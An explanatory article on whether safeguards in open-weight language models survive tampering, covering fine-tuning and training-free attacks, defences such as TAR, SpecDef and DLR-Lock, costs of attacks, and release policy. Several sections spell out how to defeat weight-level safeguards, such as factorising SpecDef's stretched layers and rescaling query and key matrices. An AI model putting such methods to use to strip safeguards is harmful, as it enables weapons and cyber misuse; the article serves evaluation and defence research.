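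ART alone did not protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against further training, as fine-tuning attacks succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without it. The best combination was ART added to TAR. Compared with the undefended model, it reduced the success rate from 77% to 43% for fine-tuning and from 99% to 67% for the attack without training. Both rates are still far too high for the defence to prevent misuse.

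*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a second study, reports a similar weakness in other kinds of model. Attacks that involved no training substantially increased harmful answers from three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and another that had received its safety training during pretraining. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing a model.

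### What a credible test needs

A tester first has to search over the attacker's settings, including the learning rate, the length of the attack and the order of the data. Carlini and colleagues proposed a check for image classifiers, and *A Few Steps Further* applies it to language models. The tester doubles the number of attack steps and sees whether the attack becomes more successful. If it does, the original attack was too short to support a claim about stronger attacks.

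The attacks must also be of different kinds. In the first version of TAR's tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings, and the two successful LoRA attacks hardly affected the average. No test can include every variation, so Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend attacks designed for the particular defence. They developed a gentler attack on TAR by studying how its loss behaved, and it was more reliable than the attacks in the original tests.

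Testers have to check the defended model's ability both before and after the attack. TamperBench allows an attack to remove a tenth of the score the defended model had before the attack. For TAR, an attack that left the model with an MMLU-Pro score of just over 0.16 would count as a success, although no attacker would choose that model over an undefended one that scores 0.45. Testers should also read some of the answers, since a model that replies in the wrong format can appear to have forgotten the subject.

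Outside testers are useful partly because they can try attacks that the developers have never seen. In the study by Che and colleagues, staff from the UK AI Security Institute attacked the 65 unlearned models with a prompting method that they kept secret from the other authors. On 60 of the models, the best fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the secret method, so testers can also use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

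Outsiders still need the developers' help to test a defence fairly. Qi, Wei and colleagues checked their versions of the defences with the original developers and tested the newer TAR model at its developers' request. These steps make it harder to blame a failure on a faulty copy.

A claim that a defence holds can be narrow. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare the problem with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. An equivalent rating for tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B might cover LoRA attacks of up to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. A provider could use such a rating to decide which fine-tuning jobs to accept, while a developer planning an open-weight release would know that it doesn't apply.

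Few developers publish such tests. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no evidence in public documents that developers of open-weight models thoroughly tested what their models could do with their safeguards removed. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without shared tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations.

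## Whether there is a limit in principle

Most trained-in defences have failed independent tests so far, but that doesn't show that a better one is impossible. A proof could settle the question for a whole class of defences, and Rosati and colleagues published such a proof in February 2026, in the same paper as their attacks on unlearned Llama models. It covers defences that slow training by increasing the curvature of the loss, and it shows that an attacker can cancel the slowdown by enlarging the model. Most existing defences fall outside this theorem, and nobody has proved that every defence must fail.

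### How curvature limits the speed of training

As in the earlier single-weight example, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at any learning rate above 2/L, where L is the curvature. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, and the attacker uses a learning rate of 1/10,000. One step removes all the error in the first direction, but removing 90% of the error in the second takes about 23,000 steps.

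For a general smooth loss, the standard bound is

T ≥ (L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε².

After this many steps T, gradient descent is guaranteed to have reached a point where the gradient is no larger than ε. The starting weights are θ₀, θ* is a point where the gradient is zero, and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance between them. L is now the fastest rate at which the gradient can change anywhere, which is at least the largest curvature. Doubling L quadruples T. On a convex loss, the steps needed by the best method that uses only gradients grow with √L, so multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the steps by 100.

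Both formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps an attack needs, but a particular attack may succeed much sooner. Raising L therefore raises the bound without proving that an attack will be slow. The evidence that raising L actually slows attacks comes from experiments.

In practice there is also a lowest useful learning rate. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models learn nothing below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small. If a defender can push the highest stable rate below the lowest useful one, an approach the researchers call convergence-rate control, no rate will work for the attacker. They also considered trapping the attacker's training in a poor local minimum of the loss, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them.

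### SpecDef

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. If a layer's output passes through a matrix with a very large singular value, a tiny change in that layer's weights can change the model's answer a great deal. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least

σ₁(W) · a · c · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂,

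where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix W. The numbers a and c are singular values contributed by the data and the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the directions line up. If either cosine is zero, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

Their defence, SpecDef (spectral deformation), applies this to a few layers. It splits a weight matrix into W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and multiplies the largest of them by a factor α to get Σ′. It then replaces W with W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ and inserts a compensating layer, C = UΣΣ′⁻¹Uᵀ, after it. Since CW′ = W, the model's outputs stay the same.

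With α = 10,000, SpecDef turns a model that multiplies its input by 2 into one that multiplies it by 20,000 and then by 1/10,000. The output is unchanged, but adding 0.0001 to the second multiplier now doubles the output. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature along that multiplier is 20,000², or 400 million, so plain gradient descent diverges at any learning rate above 0.000000005.

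The defender runs SpecDef once, before release. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. In tests with multipliers of up to a billion, scores on general exams changed by at most one point.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of the Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone ELM unlearning. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning on exam questions raised the model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% in 26 to 120 steps. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, scores stayed near or below chance, and every run at all five learning rates broke down, on average within 13 steps. The researchers counted a run as broken down when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled.

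Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. At the lowest rate, ordinary Llama needed 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning before it gave harmful answers to 60% of test questions. With a multiplier of α = 1,000, it needed only 33. Some of those runs had broken down, and the automatic classifier sometimes mistakes gibberish for a harmful answer, but the researchers acknowledge that a multiplier too small to break training can speed it up by making the gradients larger. Of the multipliers they tried, only α = 1,000,000 broke every run at every rate.

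The results for gpt-oss-20b show a similar threshold. The attack was LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data. Each cell gives the average number of steps before the run ended, with the share of harmful answers in brackets.

| Learning rate | No defence | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 580 (61%) | 16 (67%), some runs broke down | 10 (26%), all broke down |
| 0.0005 | 236 (62%) | 10 (57%), some broke down | 10 (0%), all broke down |
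| 0.001 | 193 (62%) | 10 (26%), all broke down | 10 (0%), all broke down |

Optimizers that adjust for curvature did not get around SpecDef on Llama. Muon, the most successful of them, survived in some runs at α = 10,000 but in none at α = 100,000.

### What it takes to undo the defence

Rosati and colleagues concede that anyone who recognises SpecDef can undo it by multiplying the two layers back together. They did not try to hide the change, because their theorem also covers defences that hide it better.

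Suppose a network has n layers and the largest singular value among its weight matrices is M. By the theorem, adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers can reduce the largest singular value to M^(1/k). The attacker replaces each matrix with k matrices whose product is the original, so the model gives the same outputs.

With M = 10,000 and k = 4, one stretch by a factor of 10,000 becomes four stretches by a factor of 10, because 10⁴ = 10,000. This adds at most three layers for each original layer. In the table, each M is the square of the one above it.

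| Largest singular value M | Matrices needed to bring it down to 10 | Layers added per original layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 100,000,000 | 8 | 7 |
| 10,000,000,000,000,000 | 16 | 15 |

In general, reaching a target s takes k = log M / log s matrices. Squaring M doubles its logarithm, so the attacker needs about twice as many layers and about twice as much work per training step. The defender can't keep squaring M, because the usual number formats overflow at about 3 × 10³⁸. Even a singular value of 10³⁸ would need only 38 matrices with s = 10.

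Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with one altered layer. One added layer was enough to restore training at α = 100,000, two were enough at 1 million, and three at 1 billion. The attack worked whenever each matrix's share of the multiplier was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more, which fits a single threshold between those values.

Undoing SpecDef took more memory and time when it covered a whole model. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the attacked version had to be about four times as large for α = 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The increase from four to ten times is steeper than logarithmic growth suggests, since log₁₀ α rises only from 5 to 7. The theorem gives the number of layers needed to reach a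 chosen singular value, but not the value at which training starts to work again. Moderate singular values in many layers also compound, so that value may be lower for a fully altered model.

### Accidents and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence-rate control only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, for example to stop someone from removing a model's refusals by accident. For security, where there is a deliberate attacker, they think the method can deter people with little skill or computing power but not a state that wants help with weapons.

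SpecDef is currently of limited use even against accidents, because it also blocks harmless training. An honest user who wants to adapt the model has to either abandon the attempt or undo the defence, and undoing it also removes the protection against accidents. The researchers suggest that later versions could slow training only on particular kinds of data.

SpecDef also leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so it offers no protection against the attacks without training that Kuo and colleagues studied.

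### Which defences the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues conclude that their attack applies to any open-weight defence that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. They support this with a second theorem, showing that only the weight matrices can raise the largest curvature without limit while the model's outputs stay the same. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the rest of the network does not greatly amplify signals or their derivatives. It extends to transformers under some further conditions.

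These assumptions are reasonable, but the proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. A defender may need only a large, finite slowdown, and the second theorem doesn't rule out achieving one by other means. Training can also be slow because the loss is too flat, and a defender can make each step require more compute without changing the number of steps.

Measurements by Rosati and colleagues show that their theorem does not cover earlier defences. They found no singular value above about 15 in defended Llama-3-8B models, including ones treated with TAR and RepNoise, much as in the undefended model. These defences seem to leave the loss on harmful data unusually flat, so training at a low rate makes little progress. Raising the curvature slightly then helps the attacker. In one test, the RMU model had stayed below 60% for 510 steps, but with a multiplier of 10 it passed that score in 23. RepNoise's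 resistance fell from 510 steps to 26. TAR held up somewhat better, with an average final score of 51%, although at least one run broke down. The researchers accept that their theory does not rule out such defences as a class, so these failures are evidence that current versions are brittle, but not that all versions must be.

Self-destructing models such as SEAM also fall outside the theorem, because they do not depend on inflated singular values. *A Few Steps Further* makes a broader but less formal argument that includes them. It sorts 15 defences by what their training objective protects:

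- the model's behaviour under small changes to weights or activations;
- the removal of harmful information from its activations;
- its state after a short simulated attack;
- a link that makes harmful progress damage useful abilities.

In each case the defender has to set the protection before release, while the attacker can inspect the weights and then decide how long to train. Nothing maintains the protection once the weights have moved far from their released values. This is a good reason to expect long attacks to succeed, but not proof that they must, since a link between harmful training and damage to the model could in principle outlast any practical attack. The paper's experiments included two self-destructing defences, CTRAP and SDD, but not SEAM.

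### Whether data filtering escapes

Filtering doesn't work by raising curvature, so the February theorem doesn't cover it either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery, even though a model can't output information it never received.

The counterexample is a model with one adjustable number, a. The input X is +1 or −1, the correct answer is also X, and the model answers aX. At release a = 0, so the output is always zero and carries no information about the correct answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. A guarantee based only on the absence of information would have to cover this model, so it could not ensure more than one step of resistance.

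The example is deliberately easy, and it counts training steps but not the effort of finding data. The attacker already has the correct answers, whereas filtering is supposed to help partly by forcing the attacker to find them. The example therefore rules out one kind of certificate but doesn't show that filtering fails in practice.

The same paper makes a stronger claim about the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Transformers multiply two matrices, called the query and key matrices, to determine which earlier words matter. Scaling one by α and the other by 1/α leaves the outputs unchanged but alters how the model trains. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, with three runs for each version.

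| Model | α | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A critique of *Deep Ignorance* concludes that the reported resistance is an artefact of how the released weights happened to be scaled. Its results show that scaling can change which model looks more resistant, so a fair test should let the attacker choose the scaling. They don't establish that the resistance is an artefact. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points below the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model might also learn faster with a better scaling, and an attacker would compare the two models at their best. The attack was short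 and used exam questions, while the original result concerned up to 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers. The mathematical link between scaling and learning speed holds exactly only for plain gradient descent.

### Making every step more expensive

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, accept much of the case against curvature-based defences and propose a different defence. They argue that an informed attacker can detect and reverse rescalings of the weights, and that searching for weights that resist optimization is self-defeating because the defender has to find them by optimization. In an experiment on handwritten digits, gradient descent never found weights that were both hard to train and faithful to the original model, although such weights exist. This supports the second argument, but only for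 a tiny network and two simple measures of difficulty.

The DLR-Lock method exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training needs them again to compute the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces the wide, shallow network inside each transformer layer with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers that has a similar number of parameters. The developer trains the chain to imitate the network it replaces. Running the model takes about as many calculations as before, but training it requires storing far more intermediate results.

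Sakamoto and colleagues define a locking factor κ by

cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original,

where both models must reach the same performance. For an attacker who stores every intermediate result, they derive a κ that grows at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the model's internal state and r the width of the thin layers. The bound assumes that memory limits the speed of training. An attacker can avoid most of the extra memory by recomputing results when they are needed, which adds about a third to the calculations.

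Tests on Qwen3-0.6B allowed the attacker to recompute. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach its own best loss on Wikipedia text. Including the added third, training it to that loss takes at least 6.4 times as much compute, and it never reached the original's best loss at any tested rate. Locking lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%. Like SpecDef, it also increases the compute needed for harmless fine-tuning.

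The February theorem doesn't rule this method out, because adding layers would not reduce the compute needed to train the long chains. But an attacker can copy each chain back into an ordinary network, which takes about as much compute as the locking did, and then share the unlocked model. Sakamoto and colleagues also exclude attackers who have the resources to pretrain a comparable model or distil one from the locked model's outputs. No defence in the weights can stop those attackers, so every open-weight defence has at least this limit.

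### Proofs about permitted changes

Rosati and colleagues suggest looking beyond training for security, to tools such as encryption and hardware that verifies what it runs. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal guarantee of this sort. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the original weights W₀, which fixes them without revealing them. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new weights W* and a proof that the change W* − W₀ belongs to an allowed class, such as changes of limited size or rank. Under the scheme's security definition, anyone with realistic computing power has only a negligible probability of producing a valid proof for a forbidden change.

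A company could require such a proof before it hosts or installs someone else's tuned model. The class of allowed changes would need careful design, because even a low-rank change can remove refusals. The scheme also can't prevent the training, and an attacker who runs the model privately doesn't have to provide a proof.

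## Whether raising the cost of an attack is enough

Even the best open-weight safeguards only make an attack harder, because someone with enough data and computing power can train the dangerous ability back in. People disagree about whether the extra expense and delay prevent real harm. That depends on who wants to attack a model, what they can afford, and whether they share the retrained model.

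### The price of an attack

Researchers count attacks in steps or tokens, but an attacker pays for processor time. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which comes to about 13 billion billion calculations. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, can do about a million billion a second at most. If it reaches a third of that speed, one run takes about ten hours.

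*Deep Ignorance* reports that its attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs, which fits the calculation above. At the price they assume for October 2026, $5 an hour per GPU, one full-parameter run costs about $50 and all four cost $170. If the 17 hours were for a single run, that run would still cost only $170.

The table compares these prices with the cost of the final training run of gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It uses Maiwald and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour for an H100.

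| Training run | Chip-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps of the *Deep Ignorance* attack | about 1 | $5 |
| The full attack, 10,000 steps | about 10 | $50 |
| Restoring the largest filtered protein model | 12 to 20 | $47 to $79 |
| Training gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $8.4 million |

Casper and colleagues say that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The table supports the price, but finishing in minutes would require several chips running at once, or shorter examples than the scientific papers used in *Deep Ignorance*.

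A real attacker would probably pay more, because they would not know the right settings in advance. Forty trials, the number Hossain and colleagues allowed for each attack in TamperBench, would cost $2,000 at $50 each. Larger models also need more chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But the number of calculations does not always grow with a model's full size. Gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so by the formula it needs about a quarter fewer calculations than the *Deep Ignorance* model for the same attack.

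A safeguard would have to multiply the cost of a $50 attack by 20,000 to raise it to $1 million. DETER's largest advantage over document filtering was a factor of 20, and DLR-Lock's over an unlocked model was at least 6.4. Nobody has shown that either factor would apply to this attack, but even a 20-fold increase would raise its cost to only $1,000.

### Data and skill

These prices don't include the work of finding training data. The *Deep Ignorance* team used a set of papers that other researchers had already collected and made available to people who register. Maiwald and colleagues caution that a suitable dataset may not always be available, and that some attackers don't know how to fine-tune a language model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data would be.

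Whether making an attack harder is enough depends on the safeguard. Scarce training data hardly protects refusals, because fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove them in 2023, and switching off the refusal direction requires no training. Scarcity could keep attackers from restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out, provided the missing texts are hard to find or recognise, which viral protein sequences are not.

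A shortage of good data hinders novices most, and they have the most to gain from a model's help. OpenAI's researchers noted that assembling some of the biology data for their attack probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Experts can assemble such data more easily but need the model less. This is the best argument that cost and difficulty matter, though it assumes that experts do not share their data or modified models.

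### One attacker can supply many

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, so an ordinary user doesn't need to carry out an attack. If a team spends $1 million and 10,000 people download its model, the attack has cost $100 per user.

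People already share models in this way. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of how terrorists might misuse AI, found almost no guardrails on such models. These cases mostly concern refusals, though, and someone who has rebuilt a model's knowledge of weapons may have reasons to keep the model private.

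Raising the price of an attack can still help by reducing the number of teams that can afford one. Suppose each team that can afford an attack has a 5% chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one team publishes is 92% with 50 teams and 23% with five. A safeguard that excluded nine in ten teams would therefore prevent much harm, even though the remaining five could break it. But a price of $1,000 would exclude very few teams that know how to fine-tune a model.

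The delay is also too short to help. Someone defending a hospital network or screening orders for synthetic DNA can do little in the ten hours that an attack takes.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which has a model attempt tasks and rewards the answers that score well.

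Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. The researchers also trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with 264 hacking puzzles and a computer terminal. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. O3 was then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models.

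The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was also given a browser.

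The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked version of gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the attacked version without adversarial fine-tuning. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

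The case for release therefore rested on the limits of the model's capabilities and hardly at all on the durability of its safeguards. Attacks had removed the model's refusals, and data filtering had not visibly weakened it. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

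The study may make gpt-oss look safer than it is, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the filtered documents through more pretraining. But gpt-oss probably added less risk than the comparison with rival open-weight models suggests, because the researchers did not attack those models, whose worst-case abilities must be at least as high as their reported scores.

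### Tests of later releases

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. Six described some form of safety-related data selection, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tampering tests. None of the ten mentioned a staged release or training for tamper resistance.

Thinking Machines, an American company, did run such a test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cybersecurity tasks, where they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It does not describe any further training in biology and hacking, which OpenAI carried out, so its test is a weaker guide to the worst case. It also gives no scores.

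The British and American government institutes for AI security, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in the days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release its weights in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot then released the weights. If safeguards fail before anyone has tampered with a model, their durability hardly matters, but a fine-tuning test could still show whether further training makes the model better at hacking.

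Kimi K3's success also shows that a reassuring test result can quickly become outdated. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not break into even the easiest of OpenAI's simulated networks without help. Less than a year later, an open-weight model completed a simulated network attack, although the test was different.

### Irreversible release and added risk

Some people want proof that safeguards are durable before developers release a model's weights, because release is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button" and calls for safety assurances before developers release powerful models. A developer who only hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but can't withdraw them once they are published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes everything a developer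 does before release more important.

No current safeguard can be proven durable. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, requiring that proof amounts to forbidding the model's release for now. Some supporters of the requirement would accept that result, but it would mean giving up some of the large benefits of open weights.

Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs. Security teams can use the models to find weaknesses in their own systems without depending on a few providers. Safety research benefits too. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study open weights directly to discover how shallow refusals are.

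Those who give more weight to these benefits usually judge a release by its added risk:

added risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available for download. An attacker will choose the easiest model that can do the job, so a new model adds little risk if it is harder to misuse than an existing one of equal ability. But when a model is the first to have a dangerous ability, there is no easier substitute, and its safeguard has to withstand any attack that an attacker has the resources to carry out.

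The weakness of this approach is that every release raises the baseline for the next. If developers accept any model that scores at most three points higher than existing ones on a test of dangerous abilities, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points without any single release looking alarming. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, and Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend.

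Comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one can understate the added risk, because the open-weight model is easier to misuse even when the two have the same score. Wallace and colleagues used the version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of a hosted model. Someone misusing the real o3 would first have to get past its safeguards, and OpenAI could notice and close the account.

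In practice the two sides often agree. Both can accept the release of a model that stays harmless after a thorough attack, and OpenAI tried to show that gpt-oss was such a model. They disagree about whether to release a model that an attacker could make dangerous when similar models are already available. Evidence about the cost of an attack does little to settle that disagreement, because current safeguards don't raise the cost enough to make such a model safe.

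### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release delays publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. The developer might first give a few security teams access to a hosted model, then open it to the public with monitoring, then offer fine-tuning as a service, and publish the weights last. The developer can withdraw the model at any stage before the last. Security teams can use the time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

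The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. The model was so capable that in August 2026 the company delayed releasing its weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners had access until the company published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

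A two-week delay before the weights are released is much longer than the hours a tamper-resistant safeguard might add, and defenders can plan around a known date. But the delay doesn't make the weights harder to modify after release. The developer also learns less about misuse during the delay than it might seem, because a patient attacker can avoid the monitored version and wait for the download.

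A staged release is most useful if the developer is prepared to stop. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end with open weights, but it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can be fully released, but only if the risk is acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The yellow zone calls for restricted or staged access, and the red zone for suspending the release.

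Casper and colleagues discuss an intermediate option in which the developer publishes most of a model and keeps some layers on its own servers. This would preserve some control, but attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and nobody understands well how much harder reconstruction becomes as the hidden portion grows. Sending data back and forth for every token also slows the model down.

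### What rules and official guidance ask

Official guidance increasingly treats later modification as part of a model's risk. In August 2025, UK AISI recommended giving auditors full access to open-weight models, because tests of a model's answers cannot show what it could do after someone changes its weights. Its guidance links these audits to worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to Tse and colleagues' description of the Act's Code of Practice, these providers must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the model under an open licence. Following the code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Someone who modifies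 a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, takes a broader approach. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and state which uses are prohibited.

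As described, none of these measures specifies how many training steps or how much spending a safeguard must withstand. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that developers decide whether to release a model entirely on their own judgement, without shared standards. The European rule on modified models gives companies a reason to test a tuned version before publishing it, but it is unlikely to deter someone who tampers with a model in secret or publishes it anonymously. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for the harm such a model causes.
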